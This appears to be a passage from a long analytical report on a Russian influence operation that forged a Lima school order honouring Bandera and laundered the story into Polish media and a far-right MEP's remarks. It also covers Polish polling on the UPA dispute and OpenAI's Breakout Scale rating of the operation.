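Poland commemorates the victims of the massacres on 11 July. Przemysław Czarnek, PiS's candidate for prime minister, used the day to say that Warsaw had a "moral duty" to press other capitals to stop the revival of "Nazi ideology" in Ukraine. He compared the unit's name to naming a German one after Hitler, and asked why anyone allowed Ukraine to glorify Bandera. Polskie Radio's *Polish right-wing PM hopeful renews attack on Ukraine over WWII massacres* (2026) said that this language closely echoed Russia's justifications for its invasion. Czarnek's argument drew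 on the UPA's record and Zelensky's decree, and did not depend on a forged document from Lima.

Zelensky marked the anniversary by calling for "the full truth and a Christian commemoration of the victims". Exhumations were about to begin at Ostrówki and Wola Ostrowiecka, two of the villages on Nawrocki's list.

### How each side argues its case

Ukrainian officials defended the name by pointing to what it means to the soldiers. Foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi said that for them the UPA's struggle stood only for resistance to Moscow and was "in no way directed against Poles". According to Ukrinform's *MFA*, he recalled that Ukrainian insurgents and Polish partisans had jointly attacked Soviet security troops at Hrubieszów in 1946. Sybiha wrote that the unit had picked the name itself, with "absolutely no anti-Polish intent", and that men who risk their lives to defend Europe deserve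 respect.

This is probably a fair account of the soldiers' motives. Bendyk, who is Polish and thinks Zelensky should have foreseen the outrage, also says that most Ukrainians do not connect the UPA with Volhynia. But the Polish complaint is about honouring the organisation, whatever the soldiers had in mind. The head of state grants such titles to army units, and Nawrocki argued that a state which honours the killers of another country's civilians cannot treat the honour as an internal matter. If Ukrainians do not know what the UPA did in Volhynia, a Pole may reasonably see that as part of the problem.

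Ukrainian officials reject the word genocide, point to the pre-war Polish state's treatment of Ukrainians, and note that Polish units killed Ukrainian civilians too. Tykhyi acknowledged crimes by both sides. Nawrocki answered that the command of the Home Army, the main Polish underground force, had warned against blind revenge and forbidden the killing of women and children. He wanted people who equated the Home Army with the UPA kept out of public debate. When Andrzej Szeptycki, a Polish deputy minister, said the UPA had fought mainly the Soviets and compared its members to Poland's own anti-communist partisans, critics also attacked him for his Ukrainian origins, Polskie Radio reported.

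Some Ukrainians were open to compromise. In a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology poll held between 17 and 23 June, 57% said that where Poland and Ukraine disagree about history, each should keep its own interpretation and leave the other's alone, while 33% wanted a shared one, reached through concessions and commissions of historians. The 1% in the headline of NV's *Just 1% of Ukrainians back Poland's position on UPA* thought Ukraine should meet all of Poland's demands, which few people would want of their own country.

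### What Poles told the pollsters

Pollsters carried out several surveys before La Razón's article appeared, so it cannot have influenced them. Between 12 and 14 June, before Zelensky lost the order, United Surveys asked Poles how they saw his attitude to Poland. It found that 58.3% considered it negative and 30.1% positive, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half of Poles believe Zelenskyy has negative attitude towards Poland* (2026). On 24 June SW Research asked how the withdrawal of the order would affect Poland's standing abroad. Stezhensky's *Poll shows Poland divided after Zelenskyy is stripped of White Eagle honor* (2026) reports that 36.4% thought it would strengthen Poland's standing, 31.6% thought it would weaken it and 32% could not say.

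IBRiS asked more directly whether Poles' attitude to Ukrainians had changed because of the UPA dispute and the withdrawal of the order. European Pravda's *Over one-third of Poles say their attitude towards Ukrainians has worsened* (2026), published on 2 July, gives 33.6% for "worsened", 1.8% for "improved" and 60.7% for no effect. People are not very good at reporting changes in their own opinions, and some of the 60.7% presumably disliked Ukrainians already.

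Polls of Poles on Ukraine's accession to the European Union gave different results, probably because they offered different answers. European Pravda's *Majority of Poles oppose Ukraine's EU accession* (2026), from 25 June, reports an IBRiS poll with 59.7% against and 35.4% in favour. In July, CBOS found only 40% against, but it also let people say that Ukraine should join without rushing. That answer drew 41%, while only 9% wanted Ukraine to join as soon as possible. Many of the people in no hurry would probably answer "rather not" if they had to choose between yes and no. Opposition on the CBOS question had risen by 23 points since October 2023.

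The fullest survey is the one CBOS carried out from 2 to 12 July with 938 people. Of these, 46% called Polish-Ukrainian relations bad, the highest share since it first asked in 2013, and 12% called them good. In October 2023 the share who called them bad had been 27%. The dispute cannot account for the whole increase, because CBOS did not ask in between. Roguska (2026), in *Wokół polsko-ukraińskiego sporu o imponderabilia i nie tylko*, analyses what the same people thought about the dispute itself:

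| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians have a right to their own heroes, even ones with a bad record in Polish history | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Poland should react when another state glorifies people responsible for crimes against Poles | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Nawrocki was right to withdraw the order | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Withdrawing it brings Poland more losses than benefits | 41% | 41% | 18% |
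| Politicians in both countries stir up conflict for their own gain | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| Russia benefits from the dispute | 80% | 11% | 9% |

Roguska sorted the respondents into three groups by their answers. She calls the largest group, 46% of the sample, moralists. Of these, 95% supported Nawrocki's decision, although 79% also thought that Russia benefited from the dispute. They consider the grievance just, so being told what most of them already believe about Russia gives them no reason to drop it. A warning that Russians had planted a particular story might make them doubt the story without changing their minds about Ukraine.

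Poles remained friendlier to the Ukrainians around them than these answers might suggest. In the July survey, 82% said they would accept a Ukrainian neighbour and 75% a Ukrainian doctor, though both figures had fallen by 10 points since 2023. For the first time, more Poles opposed accepting refugees (52%) than supported it.

### Design or luck

The forged order, dated 12 May, scheduled the schools' activity for 21 May. Both dates fall before the decree of 26 May. La Razón's article appeared on 26 June, a month after the decree and a week after Nawrocki's speech.

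If the forgers really sent the order in May, they wrote it before the quarrel over the unit began and cannot have meant to exploit it. Bandera is a stock figure of Russian propaganda, so they hardly needed the quarrel to think of him. Their choice of Petliura also suggests that they did not have Polish readers in mind. In his speech of 19 June, Nawrocki named Petliura as one of three historical figures on whom the two nations could build a shared memory. Someone who wanted to enrage Poles would more probably have paired Bandera with a UPA commander. On this reading, the forgers made the fake for Latin America, and Zelensky's decree happened to give it a second audience.

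The forgers probably produced the order no later than 21 May, because an order that arrived after that day could not have persuaded a school to hold an event on it, and the nine o'clock deadline for photographs would have had no purpose. The date on the order proves little, since they could have written it in June and backdated it. A copy from one school's inbox showing when it arrived would settle the question.

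The timing of the newspaper story looks less like chance. By 25 June, when somebody apparently sent the picture that La Razón used, the dispute had been in the news for four weeks, and anyone working to discredit Ukraine would have noticed it. An operator who had seen the Polish reaction might well have added the article's claim about Volhynia and pushed the story again. But it may also have taken five weeks to find a newspaper that would print the story.

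## How the story reached Poland and an MEP

A Polish weekly reported the school event, based on Peruvian press coverage, two weeks before Lima's education authority disowned the forged order on 17 July 2026. The newspaper La Razón's report of 26 June did not mention any order.

Linvill calls this narrative laundering. The term comes from financial crime, as do the usual names for its stages. In placement, someone plants a false story where others can quote it. In layering, outlets repeat it, each citing the one before, until the source is hard to find. In integration, people with audiences discuss it as ordinary news. The person who planted the story does not need to control any of the others. A newspaper that prints it in good faith is as useful as one that took money, and probably more useful, because investigators will find no payment.

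Russia has had more reason to work this way in Poland since 2022. According to the German Marshall Fund's *New Proxy, Same as the Old Proxy*, Poland's broadcasting regulator banned five Russian outlets, including RT and Sputnik, within days of the full-scale invasion. Sputnik's Polish website still kept publishing until September 2023. Russia then relied increasingly on covert methods and on Polish proxies, old and new. A Pole who would dismiss a story from Sputnik might well believe the same story in a Polish weekly that cited a Peruvian newspaper.

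### The friendly version and the controversy

La Razón's article is friendly to Ukraine throughout. Its unnamed writer describes an event meant to bring two peoples closer and introduces Bandera, Petliura and Zelensky as men whom Ukrainians associate with their identity and their fight for independence. The article quotes no critic. Much of it covers news unrelated to the school, including a European Union payment of €2.8 billion to Kyiv and Zelensky's recent remarks to NATO, Nordic and Baltic leaders. This padding makes the piece look like a routine item by a Ukraine sympathiser.

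The approving tone made the story more useful to anyone who wanted to discredit Ukraine. An article attacking the embassy might have made readers wonder who was behind it. Because this one praised the event, Polish readers could take it as an admission that the embassy was promoting Bandera openly and with some pride. The article even presented the materials the embassy was said to have supplied, which disputed the insurgents' guilt for Volhynia, as a way to encourage critical thinking.

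Leaving out the forged order, the part officials could check, also protected the story from correction. Anyone who knew the story only from La Razón would not have recognised it in the authority's later warning about a false circular.

The file name of the article's picture suggests that somebody sent it by WhatsApp. The image of La Razón's own front page for 30 June has the same kind of file name, so the staff evidently shared pictures by WhatsApp routinely, and the name does not show that the operators or any other outsider supplied this one. The two posts on X are a better lead. One of them congratulated the teachers and added that people in Peru supported Ukraine too. The age of the accounts and their earlier posts might show whether real people with an interest in the school wrote them.

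Extra, the other Peruvian outlet, presented the event as a dispute. Its headline translates roughly as "Controversy at Lima school: activity about Ukraine puts historical figures at the centre of the debate". NPR cited Extra as evidence that the event took place, but did not give the article's date. If Extra published later, somebody may have objected to the event in the meantime, or an editor may have thought that portraits of Bandera would interest readers more as a scandal than as a cultural exchange.

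According to Lautman, the operators told their superiors that they had got stories into Peruvian and Polish media accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. La Razón did not accuse Ukraine of anything. The claim better fits a report of a controversy, and it fits the later Polish article best. The operators either had those in mind or exaggerated how hostile La Razón's piece was, which would have pleased their superiors.

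OpenAI's confirmation that the articles existed does not show who placed them. The leaked documents about Politology describe payments to local media in Africa and Latin America, so possible payment is worth investigating, but nobody has shown that anyone paid La Razón or Extra. A small newsroom that needed copy could have taken the story from X, or from a message offering it, without suspecting anything. It could also have called the embassy, which would presumably have denied involvement, as it did to the education authority a few weeks later.

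### Piskorski's article

On 2 July, six days after La Razón's report, the weekly Myśl Polska ("Polish Thought") published an article by Mateusz Piskorski headlined "Zełenski jako kontynuator Bandery" ("Zelensky as Bandera's successor"). Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), an analysis by the Polish foundation INFO OPS Polska, summarises the article. Piskorski named the school and, citing Peruvian press reports, said its pupils had learned about Bandera, Petliura and Zelensky. He accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist version of Ukrainian history.

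Piskorski's main addition was the accusation. He presented a short lesson at one school in Lima as evidence of what the Ukrainian state was doing abroad. The headline was about Zelensky, whose portrait had been one of three on the wall. The forgers had only suggested a connection between Zelensky and Bandera by having teachers hang their portraits side by side, but Piskorski stated it outright.

The story also gained authority on its way to Poland, because anyone writing in Warsaw could now cite the Peruvian press. La Razón had attributed the embassy's sponsorship to a post on X, although its opening paragraph also stated the embassy's support as a fact. Laundering is effective largely because such citations are accurate. Piskorski did not have to invent or hide anything to pass the story on.

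The article came out four days after Zelensky told Ukrainians that nobody would dictate to them which heroes to respect, and nine days before the anniversary of the Volhynia massacres. The Lima story would have been useful new material for anyone writing about Zelensky and Bandera that week.

How Piskorski found the story is the least certain part of the chain. Six days is quick for an item in a Lima newspaper to reach a Polish columnist, but an automatic search for Bandera's name would have found it the same afternoon. Someone might also have sent it to him, with or without saying why, or he might have seen it on a Russian channel that had picked it up from Peru. The operators claimed credit for the Polish coverage, but their claim does not establish how the story reached him. A message from them to Piskorski or his editors, sent before 2 July, would be good evidence that they had placed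 it, but no such message is publicly known.

### Who Piskorski is

Piskorski is a political scientist who represented Self-Defence, a populist farmers' party, in the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, from 2005 to 2007. In March 2014 he went to Crimea with a group of foreign observers for the referendum that Russia staged there before annexing it. The next year he founded a small party, Zmiana ("Change"), which opposed NATO and wanted closer relations with Moscow.

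Polish security officers arrested him in May 2016. According to Espreso's *Inside Poland's pro-Kremlin network*, the authorities accused him of spying for Russia and China, which he denied. In 2018 a United Nations working group concluded that his detention was arbitrary. A court released him on bail in 2019, after three years in custody. The court has heard the case largely in private, and its current status is unclear.

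Prosecutors brought the charges years before Dark Clark, over conduct that had nothing to do with Peru. The charges are a reason to ask whether someone in Russia gave him the Lima story, but they do not establish whether anyone did. His public record is a better guide to why he wrote the article. He had argued for years that Poland was wrong to support Ukraine against Russia, and the story suited that argument whether or not anyone in Moscow had sent it to him.

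### Myśl Polska's politics

Polish émigrés founded Myśl Polska in London in 1941, and it moved to Warsaw after communism fell. It belongs to the tradition of Roman Dmowski (1864–1939), leader of Poland's National Democrats and Piłsudski's main rival. Dmowski thought Germany more dangerous to Poland than Russia, and his followers opposed Piłsudski's alliance with Petliura in 1920. Readers brought up on this tradition therefore saw Petliura as much less of a friend than Nawrocki did in his speech of 19 June.

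The weekly's contributors call their outlook political realism. They complain that Poles are too attached to the United States and overestimate their country's importance. They criticise NATO and the EU, oppose military aid to Ukraine and treat Russia as a great power with which Poland must come to terms. A Pole can hold all these views sincerely, and some did long before Vladimir Putin came to power.

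Espreso's *Engelgard, Raźny, Piskorski* (2025) places the weekly Myśl Polska at the centre of a "network of agents of Kremlin hybrid influence". Espreso is a broadcaster from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it does not distinguish very carefully between people who agree with Moscow and people who work for it. But its examples show how close some of the weekly's contributors are to the Russian position. The commentator Adam Śmiech calls the invasion a "special military operation", as Russian officials do. He also took part in a Myśl Polska debate with Scott Ritter, an American commentator who often appears in Russian media.

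Stories can also travel from Poland to Russia. InoSMI, a Russian website that translates foreign articles, published one in which Śmiech described Poland as a fanatical instigator of war and wrote of "Bandera's Ukraine". To Russian readers, it could look as if a Pole was independently confirming what their own government told them.

Myśl Polska had covered the subject of its July article before. In March 2021 the weekly ran a two-page piece by Piętka (2021), *Nowi "bohaterowie" Ukrainy* ("Ukraine's new 'heroes'"), which a bibliography of the Polish press lists under both Bandera and Zelensky. The operators, or the Peruvian papers, gave the weekly a new example for an argument it had been publishing for at least five years.

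### Which MEP responded

NPR does not name the far-right MEP who suggested the entry ban, but Wirtualna Polska's *Rosyjska operacja uderzyła w Polskę. OpenAI pokazało dowody* (2026) identifies him as Grzegorz Braun, who was among those who commented on the material after it reached the Polish media. The title of Disinfo Digest's analysis also names both Braun and Piskorski.

The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same person. OpenAI's account, as NPR and Lautman relay it, involves a single MEP, and Braun is the only one the Polish coverage singles out. There is a slight chance that Braun commented and someone else proposed the ban, because several other Polish MEPs could also be called far-right and Wirtualna Polska's phrase "among others" means that he was not the only one to comment.

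NPR paraphrases the remark without giving its date, place or audience. Braun must have made it between 2 July, when Piskorski's article appeared, and 8 October, when OpenAI described it. He had many opportunities, including a speech at a march in Warsaw on Sunday 12 July, the day after the Volhynia anniversary.

Braun's exact words matter because "suggest" could describe quite different acts, such as sharing the article on social media with a comment or telling a crowd that a government led by him would close the border to Bandera's admirers. It matters even more whether he mentioned the school, because a remark about the lesson in Lima would show directly that the story had reached him. If he spoke only about Bandera, other evidence, such as a link to the article in the same post, would be needed to show that the article prompted him.

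The accounts also differ slightly on who noticed the remark. According to NPR, the operators reported that they had prompted a response from an MEP. Lautman lists only the press coverage among their claims and credits OpenAI with confirming the response. If NPR is right, the operators were following the story in Poland closely enough to catch a politician's comment on it. They may not have known about the comment if OpenAI's investigators found it on their own.

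### Braun and his influence

Braun, born in 1967, is a filmmaker who leads the Confederation of the Polish Crown, a monarchist and ultra-Catholic party. He was a member of the Sejm from 2019 until he entered the European Parliament in July 2024 for a constituency in southern Poland, according to the encyclopedia article *Grzegorz Braun*. Until 2025 his party belonged to the larger Confederation alliance, whose other leaders expelled him when he ran for president against their candidate. He came fourth in the first round that May, with more than 1.2 million votes (6.3%).

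He is a fairly important politician in Poland. Bloomberg's *Poland's Antisemitic Firebrand Exposes Ugly Side of Economic Boom* (2026), published three weeks before the Lima story, described him as an emerging political force who saw Jews, Ukrainians and the EU as Poland's enemies. It reported that about 30 loyalists waited for him outside a Warsaw court on 28 May, when he appeared for the eighth time in a case with about a dozen charges. The best-known charge concerns his putting out Hanukkah candles in the Sejm with a fire extinguisher in December 2023.

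Braun has very little influence in the European Parliament. He does not belong to any of the political groups, which share out the committee reports and negotiate the agenda. His colleagues have repeatedly removed his immunity from prosecution. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that they did so again in March 2026, so that he could face charges for calling the gas chambers at Auschwitz "fake" and over antisemitic, anti-Ukrainian and anti-LGBT incidents during his presidential campaign. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Grzegorz Braun* lists the theft of a Ukrainian flag from the balcony of the city hall in Biała Podlaska among the alleged offences. That incident took place in 2025, a year before anyone in Lima received the forged order.

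Braun was in the news throughout the summer for reasons unconnected with Peru. On 14 July the Polish justice minister asked the European Parliament for permission to detain him and bring him in by force, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland seeks EU approval to detain far-right MEP Braun* (2026). He was accused in that case of unlawfully detaining a doctor at a hospital in April 2025. Polskie Radio's *Polish far-right MEP Braun faces four new charges over 2025 incidents* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him in August over the Ukrainian flag and three other incidents, and that he pleaded not guilty.

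A few days later the Institute of National Remembrance charged Braun with denying Nazi crimes, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish far-right MEP Braun charged with denying Nazi crimes* (2026). The institute's college had condemned the name of the Ukrainian army unit in July. Although they were not allies, Braun and the institute were briefly on the same side of an argument because of their anger at the UPA.

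### What the entry ban would have meant

An entry ban is a state's refusal to admit a named foreigner. A country in the Schengen area, the part of Europe without routine checks at its internal borders, can extend the ban to the other members by listing the person in a shared database. The European Parliament cannot impose an entry ban. Braun could have put a written question about it to the European Commission or tabled a short motion, which even an MEP without a group may do. NPR mentions no question, speech or motion in Parliament, and none is publicly known to have followed.

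The ban would also have been very hard to enforce, because border guards cannot look up a traveller's opinion of Bandera. Given his popularity in wartime Ukraine, a ban on everyone who "professed support" for him would have covered most of the country. More realistically, Polish officials would have chosen a few public figures to ban.

Poland had tried the narrower version in November 2017, when its foreign minister, Witold Waszczykowski, announced that Ukrainians with extreme anti-Polish views would not be allowed in. Border guards soon turned back Sviatoslav Sheremeta, a Ukrainian official who dealt with war graves and memorials. Braun, or anyone else on the Polish right, could have remembered that episode without help from Lima.

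### Who deceived and who only repeated

Whoever forged the order plainly meant to deceive Lima's schools. The post on X with similar wording is weaker evidence of deceit, because a teacher who believed in the activity could have copied the wording in good faith.

What has been made public can be explained without assuming that the newspapers, or anyone who repeated the story after them, lied. La Razón relied on posts by people it does not seem to have questioned. Piskorski relied on the Peruvian press and drew the conclusion he was already inclined to draw. Braun, if he relied on Piskorski, did much the same. Each of them could have checked the claim about the embassy, but each had less reason to check than the one before, because each repetition made the story look better sourced.

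This excuses some of them less than others. La Razón could have checked the story most easily, since the school and the embassy were in the same city. Piskorski made a serious accusation against a foreign country's diplomats based on a newspaper item that quoted none of them. A politician should know more than he can learn from one article before he calls for a ban on a whole category of people. But this kind of carelessness is common in politics and journalism, and it does not prove that someone worked for Russia.

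The story was also partly true, which makes the chain harder to judge than one built on pure invention. The lesson probably happened, but the embassy had not arranged it. Without the embassy, the story was about Peruvian teachers who obeyed a strange instruction, and Polish weeklies would have had little reason to publish it.

### How slowly the correction travelled

The dates show how far the correction lagged behind:

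| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after La Razón's article |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | La Razón reports the school event | 0 |
| 2 July | Myśl Polska publishes Piskorski's article | 6 |
| 17 July | Lima's education authority disowns the order | 21 |
| 8 October | OpenAI attributes the fake to Russian operators | 104 |
| 22 October | Disinfo Digest traces the story to Piskorski and Braun | 118 |
| 19 November | Wirtualna Polska covers the Polish side of the affair | 146 |

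The Peruvian denial came 15 days after the Polish article, in a memorandum the authority wrote in Spanish to head teachers about a circular. The memorandum did not mention Myśl Polska or any other newspaper. A Polish editor could have found the embassy's denial in it from July onwards, but only by searching for a forged school order that neither La Razón nor, apparently, anyone in Poland had mentioned.

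Polish readers therefore had to wait for OpenAI's report, which came 98 days after Piskorski's article. Even then, the Polish part of the story emerged slowly. Euronews' Polish edition covered the report the next day under a headline about Iran, Russia and "fake journalists", a description that applies mainly to the Iranian operation OpenAI exposed at the same time. The analysis that named Piskorski and Braun appeared two weeks later on a specialist site. Wirtualna Polska, one of the country's largest news portals, covered the story four weeks after that, more than four and a half months after Piskorski's article. Many of the portal's readers were probably hearing of the Lima school for the first time.

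None of the three newspapers is known to have corrected its story, and neither Piskorski nor Braun is known to have replied to OpenAI's findings. Outlets that published material from the Iranian operation did respond. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four invented authors, removed the author pages but did not answer NPR's request for comment. The American site Daily Kos said its staff do not review posts in its community section, and left the fake author's posts online.

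Those outlets had published articles under the names of people who did not exist, so they had something obvious to take down, whereas Myśl Polska had published a real author's opinion. Piskorski could accurately answer that he had reported what Peruvian newspapers wrote, and Braun could answer that his view of Bandera does not depend on one school. An honest correction would have to state only that the Ukrainian embassy denied any part in the event and that the order behind it was forged, rather than retract the whole story.

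## How far the operation reached, and what OpenAI's claim means

OpenAI gave Dark Clark five out of six on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts. It had never before reported disrupting an operation at that level. OpenAI also claimed that this was the first operation it had seen that had likely provoked public comment by politicians in several countries. In the public accounts of the case, only one politician, the Polish MEP Grzegorz Braun, seems to have treated a fake as true. The others who commented were officials denying or condemning a fake, so OpenAI's claim doesn't show that politicians in several countries believed the Russian fakes.

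### What OpenAI claimed

The claim covers only operations that OpenAI has investigated. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI exposed 30 of them in the two and a half years to October 2026. OpenAI also said only that the fakes were likely linked to the comments. That caution makes sense, because a politician's remarks are usually easier to find than his reasons for making them. The word "comment" is also broad enough to include a minister calling a document a forgery.

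Reporters explained the high rating in different ways. According to NPR, OpenAI considered the Lima campaign the widest-reaching it had seen because it led one political figure in one country to respond publicly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, instead pointed to fact-checks and official denials, which tend to come when a story has grown too big for the authorities to ignore. NPR's explanation fits the scale better, because Category Five requires prominent people to amplify an operation, and a minister who calls a story false is not really amplifying it.

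Johnson also describes the number as a rating of severity, but the scale mostly measures reach. A silly rumour that a film star repeats would get a higher rating than a vicious one that nobody shares.

### Who repeated the fakes and who denied them

OpenAI's claim about several countries looks quite different once the people who acted on a fake are separated from those who rejected one:

| Country | Fake | Who repeated it or acted on it | Who denied or condemned it |
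|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | The Lima school story | Braun | No politician publicly known |
| Peru | Forged order about Bandera | Probably at least one school | The director of Lima's education authority and the Ukrainian embassy |
| Ecuador | Forged instructions for a school oath | Some schools | The education minister |
| Bolivia | Recording about La Paz's water supply | No politician publicly known | The government |
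| Argentina | Story about President Milei's dogs, which the operators claimed as their work | No politician publicly known | No politician publicly known |

Ecuador had the widest range of fakes. Johnson reports that in March 2026 fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit Ecuadorians to fight for Ukraine. The operators also made and spread fake recordings of Ukraine's consul insulting Ecuadorians. Like the Lima order, the recordings made Ukrainian diplomats look bad in their host country. One of the official denials Johnson links to is an X post by Gilda Alcívar, apparently the education minister who condemned the oath. As a politician who commented publicly, she counts towards OpenAI's claim, but she was opposing the operation.

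The Bolivian fake could have done more immediate harm. During anti-government protests in May, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The city had severe water rationing in 2016, so the threat would have sounded plausible. The government publicly denied it, but this is weak evidence that many people had heard the recording. Waiting to see how far such a rumour spreads risks a rush to hoard water, so a government has good reason to deny even a small one.

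The evidence in Argentina is even weaker, because investigators had already linked Politology to the best-known items, the story about the dogs' Cartier collars and the graffiti against Milei. Any response by an Argentine politician to the collar story would count towards Dark Clark's reach only if Dark Clark was behind the story.

The Peruvian denials came from the director of an education authority and a foreign embassy, neither of them a politician in the usual sense. OpenAI's claim of "several countries" therefore holds only if denials count. Poland, Ecuador and Bolivia would then make three, if the Bolivian government's statement counts as a politician's comment. If only politicians who passed on a fake count, Poland is the only country left.

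### How the Breakout Scale works

Ben Nimmo designed the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He now works for OpenAI, whose *Event Replay* (2025) identifies him as Principal Investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. Before that he co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, was the first head of investigations at the analysis firm Graphika, and led threat intelligence at Meta. OpenAI thus grades the operations it catches, including Dark Clark, with a scale that one of its own investigators designed, but the definitions have been public for years, so anyone can check the grading.

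Nimmo pointed out in *The Breakout Scale* that researchers who expose an influence operation seldom know what it was meant to achieve, so they cannot easily judge whether it succeeded. He proposed rating operations by evidence that outsiders can observe and verify as soon as the material appears. The lower half of the scale depends on whether the material stays on one platform and whether it stays within one community, such as the supporters of a particular party.

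- **Category One:** the operation spreads within one community on one platform. A group of fake accounts on X that only follow and repost each other would belong here.
- **Category Two:** it spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
- **Category Three:** it spreads through several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** it leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
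- **Category Five:** prominent people, such as celebrities and political candidates, amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A British case from November 2019 illustrates Category Five. At a press conference, Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, held up leaked papers about trade talks with the United States. Reddit later said that accounts linked to a suspected Russian campaign had posted the papers there. The papers were genuine, so Corbyn could amplify the operation without repeating anything false.

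A clear example of Category Six comes from Houston in May 2016, when Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages to call rival crowds to the same Islamic centre, and people came.

Category Six, the highest, includes both operations that provoke a policy response and operations that call for violence. The second criterion concerns an operation's content rather than its consequences, so an operation with a handful of readers could meet it with a single post. Nimmo presumably wanted investigators to treat such a post as urgent, which is sensible, but a six therefore does not always indicate a large audience.

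### Rating the school story

The school story does not fit the lower half of the scale well because it apparently began with an email, not on social media. Nobody has publicly tied the posts that La Razón mentioned to the operators, so the evidence that the operators spread the story across several platforms is weak. This does not affect the final rating much, since a story can reach a newspaper or a politician without first becoming popular online.

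The newspaper articles are much firmer evidence. La Razón, Extra and Myśl Polska all published the story, and anyone can read what they printed. It is more debatable whether this amounts to amplification by mainstream media. The two Peruvian newspapers cover general news, so they fit the description reasonably well, even if they are not the country's most influential. Myśl Polska is a political weekly whose readers mostly already shared the article's view of Ukraine. Based on the Peruvian coverage alone, Category Four is a fair, if generous, rating.

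Braun is clearly prominent enough for Category Five. Whether he amplified the operation's story depends on whether he mentioned the school or only Bandera's admirers. Wirtualna Polska and NPR both link his remark to the Polish coverage, so the Category Five rating is probably right.

A change in Poland's border policy would be the obvious evidence for Category Six, but no Polish or European authority is publicly known to have adopted the entry ban Braun proposed. His proposal was a politician's response, which falls short of a policy response.

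However, Nimmo's definition also includes "some other form of concrete action", which probably occurred in Lima. If the event at Romeo Luna Victoria took place, teachers put up portraits and gave a lesson because Russian operators had told them to, much as people in Houston turned up to a demonstration because of a Russian Facebook page. Schools in Ecuador held an oath ceremony for a similar reason. Lima's education authority also issued instructions to its local offices in response to the forgery, which a literal reader might call a policy response.

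OpenAI still rated the operation five. It may have reasoned that the school event was bait the operators needed before they had a story to spread. The scale mainly measures what happens to a story after its release, and by that standard five is the more sensible rating. But another investigator could apply the published definition to the same facts and choose six.

### OpenAI's earlier ratings

A five stands out because most of the operations OpenAI has caught hardly reached anyone. Its first large report on the subject, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the operators had not gained significantly larger audiences through its services. It described five operations and rated none of them above Category Two. These are some of the ratings OpenAI has published since it began:

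| Published | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above Two |
| February 2025 | Chinese articles on Latin American news sites | Four |
| June 2026 | False claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, from Russia | Lower end of Three |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under invented bylines | Four |
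| October 2026 | Comments by the same Iranian operators | Two |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Five |

The two campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 are more typical of its cases. In one, accounts on X spread the false story about ChatGPT's users, and most of their posts attracted little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated it Category One but still thought it should raise concerns, because the target was a private company in a strategically important industry. The other was a Chinese campaign about American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. They encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to expose America's "dark side". That campaign also failed to spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, which puts it at the bottom end of the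 scale.

The International Burke Institute took far more work and did only somewhat better. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the operators used social media to steer people towards the institute's site. OpenAI thought the institute had reached relatively small audiences despite its elaborate construction.

The Chinese operation of 2025 is the most useful comparison because some of its articles also appeared in Peru. La República, one of the country's main dailies, published one under a headline about the "ugly truth" of how the United States profits from aid to the war in Ukraine. OpenAI rated the operation a four because the Latin American news sites had many readers. It also said that the operators might have paid for publication and that it could not tell how many people had engaged with the articles.

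That article may well have had more readers than everything Myśl Polska printed about Lima, yet Dark Clark received the higher rating. If NPR's explanation is right, Braun was the reason, and without him the Lima story would have been rated a four, like the Chinese articles in La República.

### When a rating has to change

A rating can only reflect what investigators have found by the time they publish it. OpenAI had to reassess a Russian operation called Stop News, which it first described in October 2024. A year later, in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had caught the same operation again, producing material aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. The operators had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, which they posted on YouTube. OpenAI could not have found those videos through its records of ChatGPT use.

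Dark Clark's rating could change in the same way. A five would be hard to justify if Braun's remark turned out not to mention the school, and the rating could rise if a better-known politician turned out to have repeated one of the recordings from Ecuador. The rating also assumes that the operators were behind the Lima forgery. If they found someone else's work and claimed it, the five would not apply to their operation.

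### What the scale does not measure

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that the scale avoids having to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. A story that thousands read and laughed at could therefore rate as highly as one that thousands believed. The subtitle of Nimmo's paper refers to measuring the impact of influence operations, which readers naturally understand as a change in what people think or do, but Dark Clark's rating of five is not evidence that any Poles came to think worse of Ukraine.

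The Iranian operation illustrates how articles can be widely published and still have little influence. Its articles earned a four, and one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. Yet Johnson reports that the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. People can read articles without reacting, so this does not prove that nobody noticed them. But neither the rating nor the follower count shows how many people read them.

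*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also criticizes the scale, accepting that it suits operations that try to go viral but finding it limited for those that can succeed without wide exposure. Dark Clark's fake research institute may well be an example of the latter. If the operators wanted contacts among Latin American academics, a few good ones would have been more useful to them than a large audience. Such contacts would not raise the operation's rating on the scale until something the operators published spread.

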